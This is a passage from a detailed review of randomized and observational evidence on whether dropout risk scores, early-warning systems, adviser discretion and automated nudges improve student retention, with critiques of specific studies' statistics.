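| Training | −1.5 (0.5) | −3.2 (0.9) | +0.3 (0.9) |
| Training and list | −1.1 (0.5) | −1.1 (0.8) | −1.1 (0.9) |
| Training, list and reminders | −1.3 (0.5) | −1.3 (0.9) | −1.3 (0.9) |

The trial provides no evidence that the list kept more pupils in school. Dropout fell by 0.4 points less with the list than with training alone. If that difference is about as uncertain as the estimates for all pupils in the table, adding the list could have reduced dropout by up to 0.6 points or increased it by up to 1.4, compared with training alone. Only 62% of the schools in the second group said they had received the list, so its effect on schools that did receive it could be larger.

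The list did contain information that staff lacked. It identified 82% of the pupils who would drop out, while schools' own official warnings had identified fewer than 5%. That comparison is unfair to the schools, because every warning they filed created administrative work. But principals' judgement was also skewed. They marked boys as at risk 50% more often than girls, although boys were 13% less likely to drop out.

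Training alone benefited only boys, while training with the list benefited boys and girls equally. The list apparently corrected the principals' mistake about who needed help, but the benefit to boys shrank by as much as the benefit to girls grew. Haimovich and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because it comes from comparing subgroups, and the statistical evidence is stronger for the decrease among boys than for the increase among girls. A school might still value the fairer split between boys and girls.

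The main estimate has some weaknesses. By chance, dropout before the trial had been about two points higher in the programme schools, so the researchers compared changes within schools and adjusted for pupils' characteristics. Without those adjustments, the estimated reduction was 1.0 point with a standard error of 1.8, far too uncertain to show an effect. A check on the year before the programme found no difference, as expected, but the paper reports its standard error as 0.000. That is hard to believe, because the main estimate used about as many pupils and has a standard error of 0.004.

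Other problems probably make the programme look less effective than it was. About a fifth of the programme schools said they never received the guide, and a third of the comparison schools said they had. Adjusting for this, Haimovich and colleagues estimate a reduction of 3.1 points, with a standard error of 1.3, in schools that took part because they had been assigned to the programme.

### American schools and Wisconsin's high-risk label

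Trials in the United States tested early warning systems as a package, so the effect of the scores cannot be separated from that of the meetings and monitoring that came with them. In the federal trial of 73 Midwestern schools, with about 38,000 students, schools assigned a system had slightly less chronic absence after one year, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. Perdomo and colleagues report that a second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Both trials were too short to follow ninth-graders to graduation.

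Perdomo and colleagues had nearly a decade of Wisconsin data but no random assignment, so they used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. The system labels pupils high-risk if their adjusted score is slightly below 0.785 and moderate-risk if it is slightly above. Pupils on either side are otherwise nearly identical, so the researchers can attribute a difference in graduation rates to the label. They included only pupils within 0.01 of the cutoff, in districts that had logged in to the system at least once a year.

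Among 1,888 such pupils, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A true effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval around that estimate includes both no effect and an effect more than twice as large.

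Even a precise estimate would not show what the scores add to counsellors' own judgement, because counsellors could see the scores of pupils on both sides of the cutoff. The estimate could also overstate the benefit. If a counsellor has time for one more pupil, and the label makes her choose a high-risk pupil over a moderate-risk one, the label raises the first pupil's chance of graduating and lowers the second's. The researchers would find a gap between the two, even though the school might have no more graduates than before.

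### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether Wisconsin needs individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on features of the pupils' schools, districts and communities, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They then used each model to select the 11% of pupils with the lowest predicted chance of graduating. Of the pupils selected with the full model, 39% did not graduate on time, compared with 32% of those selected with the simpler one.

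Whether those 70 pupils matter depends on how the help works. The researchers assume that it raises the chance of graduating by the same number of points for anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate. If it adds 5 points, either model's list would yield 50 extra graduates per 1,000 pupils helped. If instead the help works for one in ten of the pupils who would otherwise fail to graduate on time, the full model's list would yield 39 extra graduates per 1,000 and the simpler model's list 32. But pupils on the simpler model's list have better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help.

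The argument is strongest for a state deciding where to spend money. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and the state could give those schools smaller classes or more counsellors, which a list of at-risk pupils cannot provide. The argument is less useful to a counsellor in one of those schools, because the simpler model gives every pupil in a district the same score.

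However, Perdomo and colleagues found that individual features such as test scores were only weakly related to graduation among pupils in the same school environment. A model with an AUC of 0.80 across the whole state may therefore be much less accurate within one school, where the counsellor has to choose among pupils. The researchers attribute the pattern to Wisconsin's segregation by income and race, and caution against assuming it holds in a place like New York City.

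### Schools and staff who choose to use the scores

Most institutions adopt early warning systems without a trial, and researchers then compare schools or tutors who chose to use the predictions with those who didn't. The users may already have been working hardest to keep students, so their results could be better even if the predictions were worthless.

Montana offers its early warning system free to schools and lets them decide whether and how often to use it. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, compared changes in graduation at schools that adopted it with trends at other schools. Using the system at all was associated with a rise of 0.4 points in graduation (standard error 0.3), and uploading data several times a year with a rise of 0.8 points (standard error 0.3). The second result is statistically significant, but Clausen and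 colleagues say it should not be read as the effect of the system alone. A principal who updates the data every few weeks may also be doing many other things to prevent dropout.

They found a larger difference between individual pupils. After adjusting for background, scored pupils were 3 points more likely to graduate than unscored pupils in the same school. But some schools chose which pupils to score, and pupils who arrived after the data had been uploaded had no score. Changing schools is one of the system's risk factors, so the unscored group probably included more pupils who were likely to drop out anyway.

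Matching can remove some of these differences. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories*, the 2025 study of Massey University in New Zealand, followed 1,859 students who received support between 2022 and 2024, most of whom had a single recorded case. A central team saw a daily estimate of each student's chance of completing a qualification and used it, along with other information, to decide whom to email, call or text. The researchers matched the supported students to unsupported students on the same programme with similar scores, grades and backgrounds.

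Supported students failed 0.78 fewer courses that year than their matches, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 1.34. They had also completed an estimated 7.9 percentage points more of their qualifications, but the interval for that estimate ran from −1.4 to 17.6. Because the comparison is between students who received support and students who did not, it cannot show whether the team would have helped students just as much without the scores.

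The two groups also probably differed before the support began. By the end of the year of support, the supported students had failed 3.6 fewer courses than the other group in their whole time at the university. The gap grew by only 0.78 courses during that year, so most of it apparently existed already. Earlier support is unlikely to explain the initial gap, because few of the students had received support in more than one year.

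This kind of bias is hard to avoid here because, when staff contacted only one of two students with the same score, they may have known something that was not in the data. The more advisers use such knowledge, the less researchers can rely on matching students by their records. The bias could go either way, since staff might favour students in deeper trouble or those most likely to respond. The researchers calculate that a hidden factor would have to multiply the odds of receiving support by about 2.5 to explain away the result for failed courses that year.

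### Trials of the help itself

In some trials, researchers use a score to select students and then randomize who gets help. These trials test whether contacting such students works, which is useful to know before attributing a disappointing result to the forecast or the adviser. In a large trial at the Open University in Britain, Herodotou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned motivational contact to some students with a predicted 31–40% chance of completing. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* reports that significantly more of the contacted students stayed.

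A trial at Curtin University in Australia had a less encouraging result. The university randomly chose which first-year students identified as at risk of failing or withdrawing would receive proactive contact and flexible advice. Students at medium risk, who were still somewhat engaged, were more likely to withdraw if they received this support, according to The Educator's *A ‘wake-up call’ on student equity support*. Leaving early may be the right choice for some students, particularly if they would otherwise fail and still owe fees. But the result challenges the assumption that a call never drives a student away. If that assumption held, it would help a college judge its advisers' overrides.

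Neither trial compared advisers who had scores with advisers who did not, because both groups consisted of students already selected by score. The same is true of a trial reported by the British research centre TASO, which compared phone calls with an email for students who had stopped engaging.

### Why accurate scores made so little difference

If advisers already know who is in trouble, even an accurate score adds nothing. That could explain the Dutch result if the counsellors and the model relied on the same early grades. The same may be true in small schools. Most staff whom Clausen and colleagues interviewed at small Montana schools said they knew their students well, although they still valued the system. But prior knowledge cannot explain the Guatemalan result, because principals there had badly misjudged girls' risk and the list apparently changed whom they helped.

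Limited staff time fits the Guatemalan evidence better. If staff were already giving all the help they could, a list cannot increase the total, so some pupils gain and others lose, much as girls and boys did. The programme reduced dropout by 2.0 points in larger schools and by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points in smaller ones. In interviews, staff who taught several grades in one classroom said they had no time for the programme. But larger schools also tend to have more secondary schools nearby, so their pupils may have found it easier to continue.

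There is also good evidence that staff often lack effective help to give. In Guatemala, training staff in what to do reduced dropout without any list, and adding the list did not reduce it further. This agrees with Plak and colleagues' explanation of the Dutch result, and with MDRC's report that college advisers struggled with how to discuss risk data with students. But no Guatemalan school received the list without the training, so the trial can't show what a list does for staff without training.

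The scores may never have influenced anyone in some schools. In Montana, 39% of the schools that answered a survey used no data when deciding how to help students, though only 23% of the people contacted responded. About two-thirds of Wisconsin's districts log in to the state's system each year, but a district can download every score in one visit, so logins are a poor measure of what counsellors did with the scores.

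A trial could separate these explanations by recording whom advisers in both groups contact and why, as the trial at eleven universities did. If advisers with scores contact the same students as advisers without them, either the scores added nothing to what advisers already knew or advisers didn't use them. If advisers with scores contact students at greater risk, but no more students stay, the help is probably too weak or the trial too small. A college could also test whether advisers lack time by randomly assigning smaller caseloads as well as scores. If scores helped only the advisers with smaller caseloads, the college would need to hire more advisers before it could expect much from the software.

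## The eleven-university advising trial and what its advisers knew

The eleven-university trial, Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), tested an approach to advising in which risk scores were only one part. Georgia State University led it with a federal grant, and the research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated it. Georgia State's advisers kept unusually detailed records of what they did for each student and sometimes why. These records give some idea of what information the advisers had that a model lacked.

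### What the students received

The trial began in autumn 2016 with 10,489 new students, all of whom had low family incomes or were the first in their family to go to college. According to *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023), a randomly chosen half each had a dedicated adviser, who in most cases started with no more than 150 students. The adviser planned courses with each student, updated the plan regularly, watched for alerts from software that tracked the student's progress, and got in touch when the plan or an alert suggested trouble. The other half had their university's usual advising, which generally meant larger caseloads, shorter meetings and fewer calls from the adviser.

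As in the American school trials, the effect of the alerts can't be separated from the effect of the rest of the package. To measure what the alerts added, the trial would have needed a third group whose advisers had small caseloads and course plans but no alerts.

The alerts are especially unlikely to explain any difference at Georgia State, because the comparison group's advisers also used data to decide whom to contact. The university had already reduced its usual caseload from 700 students per adviser to 300, and the trial halved that. Three specially trained advisers worked with the programme's students at any one time. They could see a risk score, called the "predicted support level", in EAB's Navigate software, but students could not. Georgia State leaves race and ethnicity out of its early warning systems.

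### Results after six years

Rossman and colleagues counted a student as having graduated if she earned a bachelor's degree anywhere by spring 2022. They counted her as persisting if she had graduated or was still enrolled at least half-time.

| Students analysed | Outcome | Usual advising | MAAPS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All universities (10,037) | Graduated | 70% | 70% | 0.69 |
| | Persisted | 77% | 76% | 0.11 |
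| Georgia State (964) | Graduated | 61% | 68% | 0.018 |
| | Persisted | 72% | 77% | 0.12 |
| Georgia State, Black students (418) | Graduated | 55% | 70% | 0.002 |
| Georgia State, other students (520) | Graduated | 68% | 69% | 0.82 |
| California, Riverside (995) | Graduated | 78% | 77% | 0.72 |
| | Persisted | 85% | 80% | 0.06 |

The trial had about 5,000 students in each group, so its overall result is precise enough to make an average gain of more than about 1.5 percentage points in the graduation rate unlikely. The programme did change students' experience of advising, at least among the roughly 8% who answered a survey in 2019. Among these respondents, 89% of those in the programme said an adviser had contacted them at least twice to arrange a meeting, compared with 65% of the others.

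The Riverside result is weak evidence of harm. It counts as significant only because Rossman and colleagues set the threshold at 0.10 instead of the usual 0.05. Graduation rates were almost the same in both groups. Most of the difference in persistence comes from students who were still enrolled in their sixth year, 38 in the comparison group and 20 in the programme group. By then Riverside had not offered the programme for three years.

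Rossman and colleagues also report that Riverside's effect on persistence differed significantly from the effect elsewhere, with a standard error of 0.01. That standard error can't be right, because Riverside's own effect has a standard error of 0.02, and comparing it with other universities can only add uncertainty. Their comparison of Georgia State with the others has the same problem. If I replace the published figure with a realistic standard error of about 0.03, Georgia State's effect on graduation still differs significantly from the rest, but Riverside's effect on persistence does not.

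### Why only Georgia State?

One explanation is that Georgia State ran the programme for longer. Rossman and colleagues write that it lasted six years there and three at the other ten universities, but elsewhere in the same report they say it ended at Georgia State in spring 2020, the end of the fourth year. The earlier *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Alamuddin and colleagues, 2021) also gives spring 2020, so four years is probably correct.

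That report has some evidence that duration mattered. After two and a half years, when all eleven universities were still running the programme, students at Georgia State, Oregon State and Purdue had significant or nearly significant gains. By the end of the fourth year, the gains had faded at Oregon State and Purdue, which had stopped the programme, but not at Georgia State. Duration may therefore explain why Georgia State's gains lasted, but not why the other eight universities had no clear gains while the programme was still running.

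How universities organised advising may explain more. At Georgia State, which already had a central advising office, the programme's adviser was the student's only adviser. Eight universities kept each student's departmental adviser and added the programme's adviser. Some departmental advisers questioned why the new advisers were needed, and students often preferred the adviser they already had. At four universities, between a third and half of the programme's students had not met their new adviser in person by the end of the second year. One other university gave students only the programme's adviser and had no significant gains, but it had only two of its three planned advisers for most of the project, and its alert system arrived late.

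Georgia State also had years of practice in contacting students before they asked for help. Its programme advisers did not contact students more often than those elsewhere, but Rossman and colleagues thought its alert tools and support services were better. The tools may have made the programme more effective, but the comparison group benefited from much of the same practice, so the tools don't easily explain a gap between two groups at the same university.

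Chance could also account for part of the result. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each of eleven universities. If the programme did nothing, about two of those 22 tests would still be significant at the 0.10 level, and two were. If the programme had no effect on graduation anywhere, the probability that at least one university would have a p-value of 0.018 or lower is 1 − 0.982¹¹, or about 18%.

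But Georgia State was the university most likely to succeed, because it had developed the approach. Its students also had grades 0.16 points higher after four years (p = 0.001), which is harder to attribute to chance. The real gain is probably smaller than 7 points. With about 480 students per group, the trial at a single university could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more, and significant results from trials that small tend to overstate the effect.

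The result for Black students needs more caution. The evaluators did not analyse them as a separate group until the four-year report, after learning that the universities' alliance was planning an initiative to support Black students. Black students in the programme averaged 23.3 interactions with advisers over four years, compared with 21.2 for other students. This 10% difference seems too small to explain a gain of 15 points for Black students and 1 point for the others.

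Another result also suggests that chance played a part. Among all 562 students from underrepresented minorities at Georgia State, most of them Black, the graduation rate rose by only 6 points. If 418 of those students gained 15 points, the remaining 144 or so must have graduated about 20 points less often with the programme than without it. There is no obvious reason why the same advisers would help one group so much and harm the other.

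### Three conditions for expert targeting

Georgia State's programme advisers logged 5,269 meetings over four years. For each meeting, they ticked the actions they had taken from a list of 20 types, such as advising a student to correct her schedule or see an instructor. They also wrote 1,888 comments. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Kara Schechtman and four colleagues used these logs to study whether the advisers acted on private information and whether that helped students.

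In their notation, X is what an algorithm can see about a student, U is relevant private information, A is whether the adviser takes a certain action, and Y is whether the student then does well. They call an action "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions:

1. The action helps this student: P(Y=1 | do(A=1), x, u) > P(Y=1 | do(A=0), x, u).
2. The private information makes the adviser more likely to act: P(A=1 | do(U=u), x) > P(A=1 | do(U=1−u), x).
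3. The action helps this student more than it would help someone with the same records but different private information.

The "do" means that the variable is set from outside, as in an experiment, rather than observed. The third condition compares the two kinds of student on the gain in the first condition.

In one logged case, a student could not walk far because of a health problem, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Suppose this raises such a student's chance of a good term from 60% to 80%, but only from 80% to 81% for a student without the problem. If the adviser suggests it to most students who mention such a problem and to few others, the action meets all three conditions. It would fail the second condition if she suggested it to everyone, and the third if it helped everyone equally.

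### Why the logs cannot prove expertise

Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of X, A and Y alone can't establish that an action was expertly targeted. They construct two situations that produce identical records, though only one involves expertise. With one choice of numbers, the proof works as follows.

Two colleges each have 800 students with the same records. At the first, 400 students have a problem that only the adviser knows about. She helps all 400 of them and 200 of the others, chosen at random. Her help works for everyone with the problem and for half of those without it, and nobody does well without help. The college's records therefore show that 500 of the 600 students who got help did well, and that none of the 200 who did not get help did well.

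At the second college, the adviser knows nothing beyond the records. She helps 600 students at random, and her help works for five in six of them. As at the first college, 500 of the 600 do well, and none of the other 200 do. The first adviser meets all three conditions and the second does not, but nobody could use the records to tell which adviser was which, however many students there were.

### Swapping actions between similar students

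The researchers therefore tested for something weaker, a link between actions and outcomes among students with nearly the same records. Expert targeting always produces such a link, except in rare cases where two effects exactly cancel out. But a link can also exist without expertise, as at the second college.

They adapted a test of human predictions that Alur and colleagues developed in 2023 and applied to medical triage. If a doctor's predictions are still linked to outcomes after controlling for all the data available to an algorithm, the doctor must be using other information, because a prediction that nobody acts on can't change the outcome. An adviser's action can change the outcome, so the same link is weaker evidence that she had other information.

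The test pairs students who arrived with similar school grades, test scores and family finances. Suppose an adviser warned only one student in a pair about her progress, and only one of the two then earned a term GPA of at least 3.5. If the warning had no link with grades beyond what the records explain, either student is equally likely to be the one with the higher GPA.

Schechtman and colleagues made 800 such pairs for grades and 700 for returning the next term. They created 1,000 altered copies of the data, swapping the actions within each pair with a probability of one half, and counted how often actions and outcomes matched. An action passed if it matched the outcome more often in the real data than in nearly all the copies, after a correction for running 40 tests on each outcome. They also tested for the opposite pattern, because a good adviser may concentrate on students heading for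 low grades.

Swapping changes the count only if the two students differ in both action and outcome. For advice to schedule an appointment, 121 of the 800 pairs differed in both. The student who got the advice had the lower grades in 76 of those pairs and the higher grades in 45.

Five of the 20 types of action passed. Developing a course plan was linked to higher grades, and recommending a schedule was linked to returning the next term. The other three were linked to lower grades: advising students to make an appointment, to correct their schedule, or to deal with problems progressing through their degree. The researchers think advisers gave this advice to students in trouble, although the test can't rule out that the advice did harm. No first-year action passed when the outcome was graduation or persistence after four years.

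### How much does the two-thirds figure show?

The five types of action that passed the test account for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions analysed, or 67%. *Discretion in the Loop* therefore estimates that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were "plausibly" expertly targeted. This estimate counts every action of a type that passed, although the test detects only a link across the whole type.

If advisers had known which student was heading for lower grades in a quarter of the 121 pairs for appointment advice and given the advice to that student, and had chosen at random in the rest, the expected split would be about 76 to 45, which is what the researchers found. The other three actions linked to grades had similar splits. A type of action can therefore pass even when most of its actions reveal nothing about private information, though this doesn't show that a quarter of the actions were expertly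 targeted.

Which actions pass also depends on how the test is set up. The researchers repeated the test with other GPA thresholds, with students whose transfer status was unknown, and without the students of one adviser whose logs were less reliable.

| Action | Number | Passes at every GPA threshold? | Passes with unknown transfer status included? | Passes without the one adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
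| Develop a course plan | 1,810 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommend a schedule | 1,601 | Not applicable | Yes | No |
| Schedule an appointment | 1,035 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Address progression problems | 666 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct a schedule | 503 | No | No | Yes |

Only the result for appointment advice, which made up 12% of all actions, holds in every version of the analysis. According to the paper's text, leaving out the adviser did not change the results, but in its table the p-value for recommending a schedule rises from 0.04 to 0.16. That result was already fragile because it depended on 32 informative pairs, split 24 to 8.

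A more serious problem is that the researchers matched students on data from when they enrolled, which left out college grades. Those grades predict dropout much better than school results do. If an adviser warned a student in her second year because she had failed two courses in her first, the warning could count as evidence that the adviser had information the university's software lacked, even though the software had the same grades. Also, the outcome was GPA for the term in which the adviser acted, so an adviser who responded to a failed midterm would seem to have foreseen a low grade that the student had already partly earned.

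The advisers' actual risk scores were not available either, so nobody can tell whether an action followed a flag, overrode one or had nothing to do with the score. The comments only hint at how advisers used the software. One adviser mentioned its progress markers, or similar warnings, in 495 comments, while two others did so in one comment and four comments respectively. Only the programme's advisers kept these logs, so the study also can't link their use of private information to the programme's effect on graduation.

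Some of the links probably arose because students asked for help. In all 243 comments where advisers gave a reason for recommending a schedule, the student had asked to discuss it. A student who asks about next term's courses is probably planning to come back, whatever the adviser recommends. But students started fewer than one in twenty of the advisers' logged interactions, so many of these requests probably came up in meetings that the adviser had arranged.

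The figure could also be too low for some kinds of expertise. Advisers recommended a schedule to most students, so the fact that a student received one reveals little, but its contents could reflect what the adviser knew. In 81 cases, the comments explicitly link a recommendation to a student's situation, such as a heavy course load or a placement test result. The test treats all these recommendations as the same action. It also has little chance of detecting rare actions, such as referring a student to disability services, which advisers did only twice.

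The version published in November 2025 is a one-page conference abstract that does not resolve these problems. It repeats the two-thirds estimate and gives no other figures. It adds a claim that one style of advising drew out more information about students' lives and was associated with higher graduation rates. Georgia State had only five programme advisers over the whole period, so a difference between styles may be a difference between two or three advisers or the students they advised.

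### The reasons advisers gave

The comments are better evidence of private information than the test is, because they sometimes record it directly. One adviser learned that a student was staying with friends and family because her mother was looking for somewhere to live. Another found that a student was at college mainly because his father had pressured him, and looked for classes that might inspire him. When a student wanted a break from maths, an adviser urged them to take the course anyway to stay on track.

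To see how common such information was, the researchers coded the reasons advisers gave for seven types of action, excluding schedule recommendations. The total in their table, 318 reasons, includes 84 for three types of action that failed the test and omits seven for developing a course plan, which passed. The table below sorts the 318 reasons by whether a university could record the information without a conversation.

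| Could a model have had this information? | Reasons | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly yes | Low engagement (109), unpaid balances and similar financial holds (56), not registered (12), degree progress (11), scholarship rules (9), missing documents (5), other holds (3) | 205 |
| Partly | Trouble with a course (29), course load (19), credits and placement tests (12) | 60 |
| Mostly no | Choice of major (27), personal circumstances (8), thoughts of transferring or leaving (6) | 41 |
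| Not a sign of risk in itself | The student asked | 12 |

The boundaries between these categories are debatable. A gradebook can show that a student is failing a course, but not that she dislikes it or feels unable to keep up. Credits from exams taken at school should be in the records, but advisers often heard about them first. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the reasons concern things a university could record, and only about one in eight depends mainly on what a student says.

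Low engagement was by far the most common reason. Advisers gave it 109 times, always for advising a student to schedule an appointment. The category includes students who seemed standoffish in a meeting, which only the adviser could notice, but most students in it had missed an appointment or had not made one. That information was private only because the researchers' enrolment data did not include it, and a calendar could have supplied it.

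The eight mentions of personal circumstances probably understate how often they mattered. Advisers did not have to write comments, and the researchers counted a reason only when an adviser stated it clearly. Only six comments about developing a course plan, the most common of the passing actions, gave any reason. Advisers may also have been more likely to note a missed appointment than a family problem a student had shared in confidence.

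The advisers' conversations may also have been of little use for choosing whom to contact. The advisers were already in regular touch with everyone on their caseloads, so what they learned mainly helped them decide what to suggest. But an adviser with 400 students who is choosing whom to call might find a record of missed appointments more useful than anything she remembers about the few she has recently met.

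## Acting on the score without an adviser, and choosing whom to help

A college could have software email every student whose risk score passes a threshold, without involving advisers. This costs almost nothing per student, and nobody can override the list. To measure what advisers add, a trial would randomly assign flagged students either to an automatic message or to an adviser who has seen their scores, and count how many in each group stay enrolled. None of the trials below does exactly that, though one in Nottingham comes fairly close.

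### Warning emails at a German university

In *Keeping an Eye on Students*, Berens, Henao and colleagues (2026) tested acting on the score directly. A model estimated students' probability of dropping out, and the university emailed warnings to those at risk. According to the trial's registry entry, Berens's *FragSte* (2025), the researchers planned for 1,600 students and chose at random who would get the emails, which told students that the university offered various kinds of support. The trial ran from March 2018 to June 2019, with one wave of students in their second semester and another in their third.

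On average, the emails had no significant effect. Students who had been active before the warning, particularly outside science and engineering, registered for up to two fewer exams and got slightly better grades, so they may have deliberately lightened their workload. Inactive students did not respond. In structured programmes, students became slightly more likely to drop out.

These differences between groups are much less certain than the average. The researchers registered the trial almost six years after it ended, and the entry lists no subgroups. The project's final report, *FragSte 2.0*, also differs on who responded. It reports that active students in computer science, mathematics and natural sciences registered for more exams after a warning, while students in economics and engineering showed no significant change. Both accounts, however, include weak evidence of more dropout in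 some programmes.

A warning could plausibly lead a student to leave college. EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018) describes a working mother who said she left because of early-warning messages, which came in a month when both her children had flu. The story comes from a co-founder of a company that sells such systems, who had little reason to invent it, but it is only one case. The Curtin University trial, in which some students were more likely to withdraw after proactive support, is stronger evidence that contact can backfire, although that support involved much more than an email.

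Inactive students may not have responded because some of them never intended to study. *FragSte 2.0* cites two German studies estimating that about 30% of students enrol without intending to study. Some enrol to get a student travel pass or child benefit. A model can correctly predict that such a student won't graduate, but an email is unlikely to change that.

It isn't clear that advisers would have done better. At the Dutch university in *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education*, counsellors received the risk information instead of the students, and dropout didn't fall there either. In the German project, though, personal contact did increase participation in an online self-assessment of motivation. Between 4% and 9% of students accepted an invitation to try it, even with small payments on offer, compared with 44% of those approached in their classes.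 Part of that gap must reflect differences between students who go to class and those who don't.

*Effects of Early Warning Emails on Student Performance* (Klenke, Massing and colleagues, 2023), a smaller German study, examined automatic emails to students with a low predicted chance of passing a statistics exam. The estimated effect was positive but imprecise.

### Emails about tutoring in Milan

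At the Politecnico di Milano, a model predicts first-year engineering students' dropout risk from their background and first-semester results. In *Nudging communication for students at risk*, Agasisti, Cannistrà and Paganoni (2026) used these scores to decide whom to email about free tutoring. In a 2020–21 pilot, the university emailed only students with a risk above 90%. The researchers compared students just above and just below that cutoff and found no sign that the email increased sign-ups. They suspected that most of these students had already left or decided to leave.

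The main experiment, a year later, covered 2,000 students with risks between about 25% and 90%. Each student received one of three emails, chosen at random. The first only described the tutoring. The second added that it had helped earlier students "like you who have encountered difficulties in their first exams". The third mentioned the professional satisfaction that follows the sacrifices of a degree.

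The email about earlier students raised sign-ups by about 2 percentage points compared with the plain one, but the difference is significant only at the 10% level. The third version made no measurable difference. The published odds ratio implies that about 5% of students signed up after the plain email and nearly 8% after the one about earlier students, which is roughly 17 extra students out of 687. If tutoring prevented one in ten of those 17 from dropping out, the better wording would have kept about two more students enrolled.

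Nobody knows how much the tutoring itself helps. In the pilot year, high-risk students who were tutored earned about six more credits than similar students who were not, but students who sign up may be more determined to begin with.

Every student in the main experiment got an email, so the experiment compared wordings and can't show whether emailing is better than doing nothing. It also measured sign-ups, not dropout.

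### An email or a phone call at Nottingham Trent

TASO's *Final analysis report* (2023), which is still marked as a draft, comes closest to measuring what a person adds when students are flagged in the same way. Nottingham Trent University tracks log-ins, attendance, library loans and other signs of activity. Its software sends an alert after 10 days in term time without activity for a first-year student, or 14 days for an older student. The alert follows a fixed rule and is not a risk score, although this inactivity is strongly associated with failing to progress.

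The university randomly divided 26,667 undergraduates into two groups in autumn 2022, and 2,207 of them later triggered an alert. Students in one group got an email telling them to expect a support call within 24 hours unless they opted out, and a central team then tried up to twice to phone them. Students in the other group got an email inviting them to request a call. The software also notified each student's personal tutor, who could take the student off the contact list but did so only occasionally, for example when the student was on a study break.

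Both groups got an email and could talk to someone. The trial tested whether the university should call students by default or wait for them to ask.

| Outcome after the first alert | Call by default (1,045 students) | Call on request (1,162 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a call | 41% | 3% |
| Engagement over the next 10 days (scale of 1 to 5) | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| Timetabled sessions attended | 13% | 14% |
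| Another alert that term | 41% | 41% |
| Engagement early the next term | 2.24 | 2.28 |

Calling students by default reached far more of them than letting them book a call. Only 50 students booked one, and 19 of those didn't pick up. But none of the differences in engagement or attendance between the two groups was significant, and most were close to zero.

Most students in the first group never answered, so these averages could still hide a benefit to those who talked to someone. After adjustment for students' characteristics, the effect on engagement over the first 10 days was 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.08. If calls affect only the students who answer, dividing by the 38-percentage-point difference in contact puts the effect on those students between −0.10 and 0.22 points. The upper end is almost 0.3 standard deviations, so the trial doesn't rule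 out a modest benefit. The five-point engagement scale is also crude and can miss small improvements among very inactive students.

The results for the following term are harder to interpret because students in the email group who triggered a second alert also got automatic calls, which made the two groups more alike. Another 170 students got the wrong treatment because of an administrative error, though excluding them barely changed the results.

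A more puzzling problem is that 7.8% of the first group triggered an alert, compared with 8.7% of the second. The university treated the groups identically until the first alert, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 100 trials. TASO considers the proportions generally balanced, and the students who triggered alerts in the two groups were similar in most recorded respects. Still, something may have gone wrong in how students entered the analysis.

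For a college deciding whether to replace advisers with messages, the trial has two bigger limitations. The callers came from a central team, so most students presumably spoke to a stranger rather than an adviser who knew them. Withdrawal data were also not available in time, so nobody knows whether the calls kept anyone enrolled. TASO commissioned two trials, but the report covers only the one at Nottingham Trent.

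### Why the students at highest risk may gain least

In all these trials, the university contacted students because they seemed likely to fail or leave. Suppose a college can contact 100 students. If it picks 100 with an 80% risk of leaving and contact lowers that to 78%, it prevents 2 departures. If it picks 100 with a 40% risk and contact lowers that to 30%, it prevents 10. Ranking students by risk score would select the first group. The precision of that list as a forecast would also be twice as high, at 80% instead of 40%.

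The opposite can happen if the help is strong enough. An emergency grant might lower the first group's risk from 80% to 50% by paying debts that would otherwise force students out, and the college would then keep 30 more students. Whether to start with the students at highest risk therefore depends on what help the college can offer.

After the pilot, the Milan researchers excluded students with a risk above 90% because they thought an email could do little for them. *FragSte 2.0* distinguishes two groups of engineering students who are unlikely to graduate. One group registers for exams but passes few or none, and the other barely registers. The report describes the first group as more promising for extra support because those students are at least trying. That is a sensible guess, but the project did not test it.

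### Financial-aid reminders in New York

Athey and colleagues could test such guesses because they had data from a randomized experiment with more than 53,000 students. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the non-profit ideas42 sent texts and emails to community-college students who had not yet renewed their federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who filed by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

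The researchers then asked what would have happened in 2017 if the university had reminded only half of the students. Because reminders had been assigned at random, they could compare ways of choosing that half without a new experiment. Some students had, by chance, been treated as a given rule would have treated them, and their outcomes show how that rule would have performed. The researchers always built a rule from one part of the data and tested it on another.

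| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the benefit of reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Those least likely to file without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| Those with the largest effect, estimated by a flexible machine-learning method | 68% |
| Those with the largest effect, estimated by a simpler model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most was clearly worse than choosing students at random. Even prioritizing those most likely to file worked well, though not as well as the simpler model.

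That model predicts each student's chance of filing without a reminder and assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of filing by the same amount. If a reminder multiplied the odds by 1.3, a student with a 50% chance would rise to 56.5%, a gain of 6.5 points. A student with a 5% chance would gain only 1.4 points, and one with a 95% chance 1.1 points. The best students to remind are therefore those whose chance of filing is near 50%. The flexible method makes no such assumption, but it had to estimate each student's response from noisy data, and it did slightly worse even with 25,000 students.

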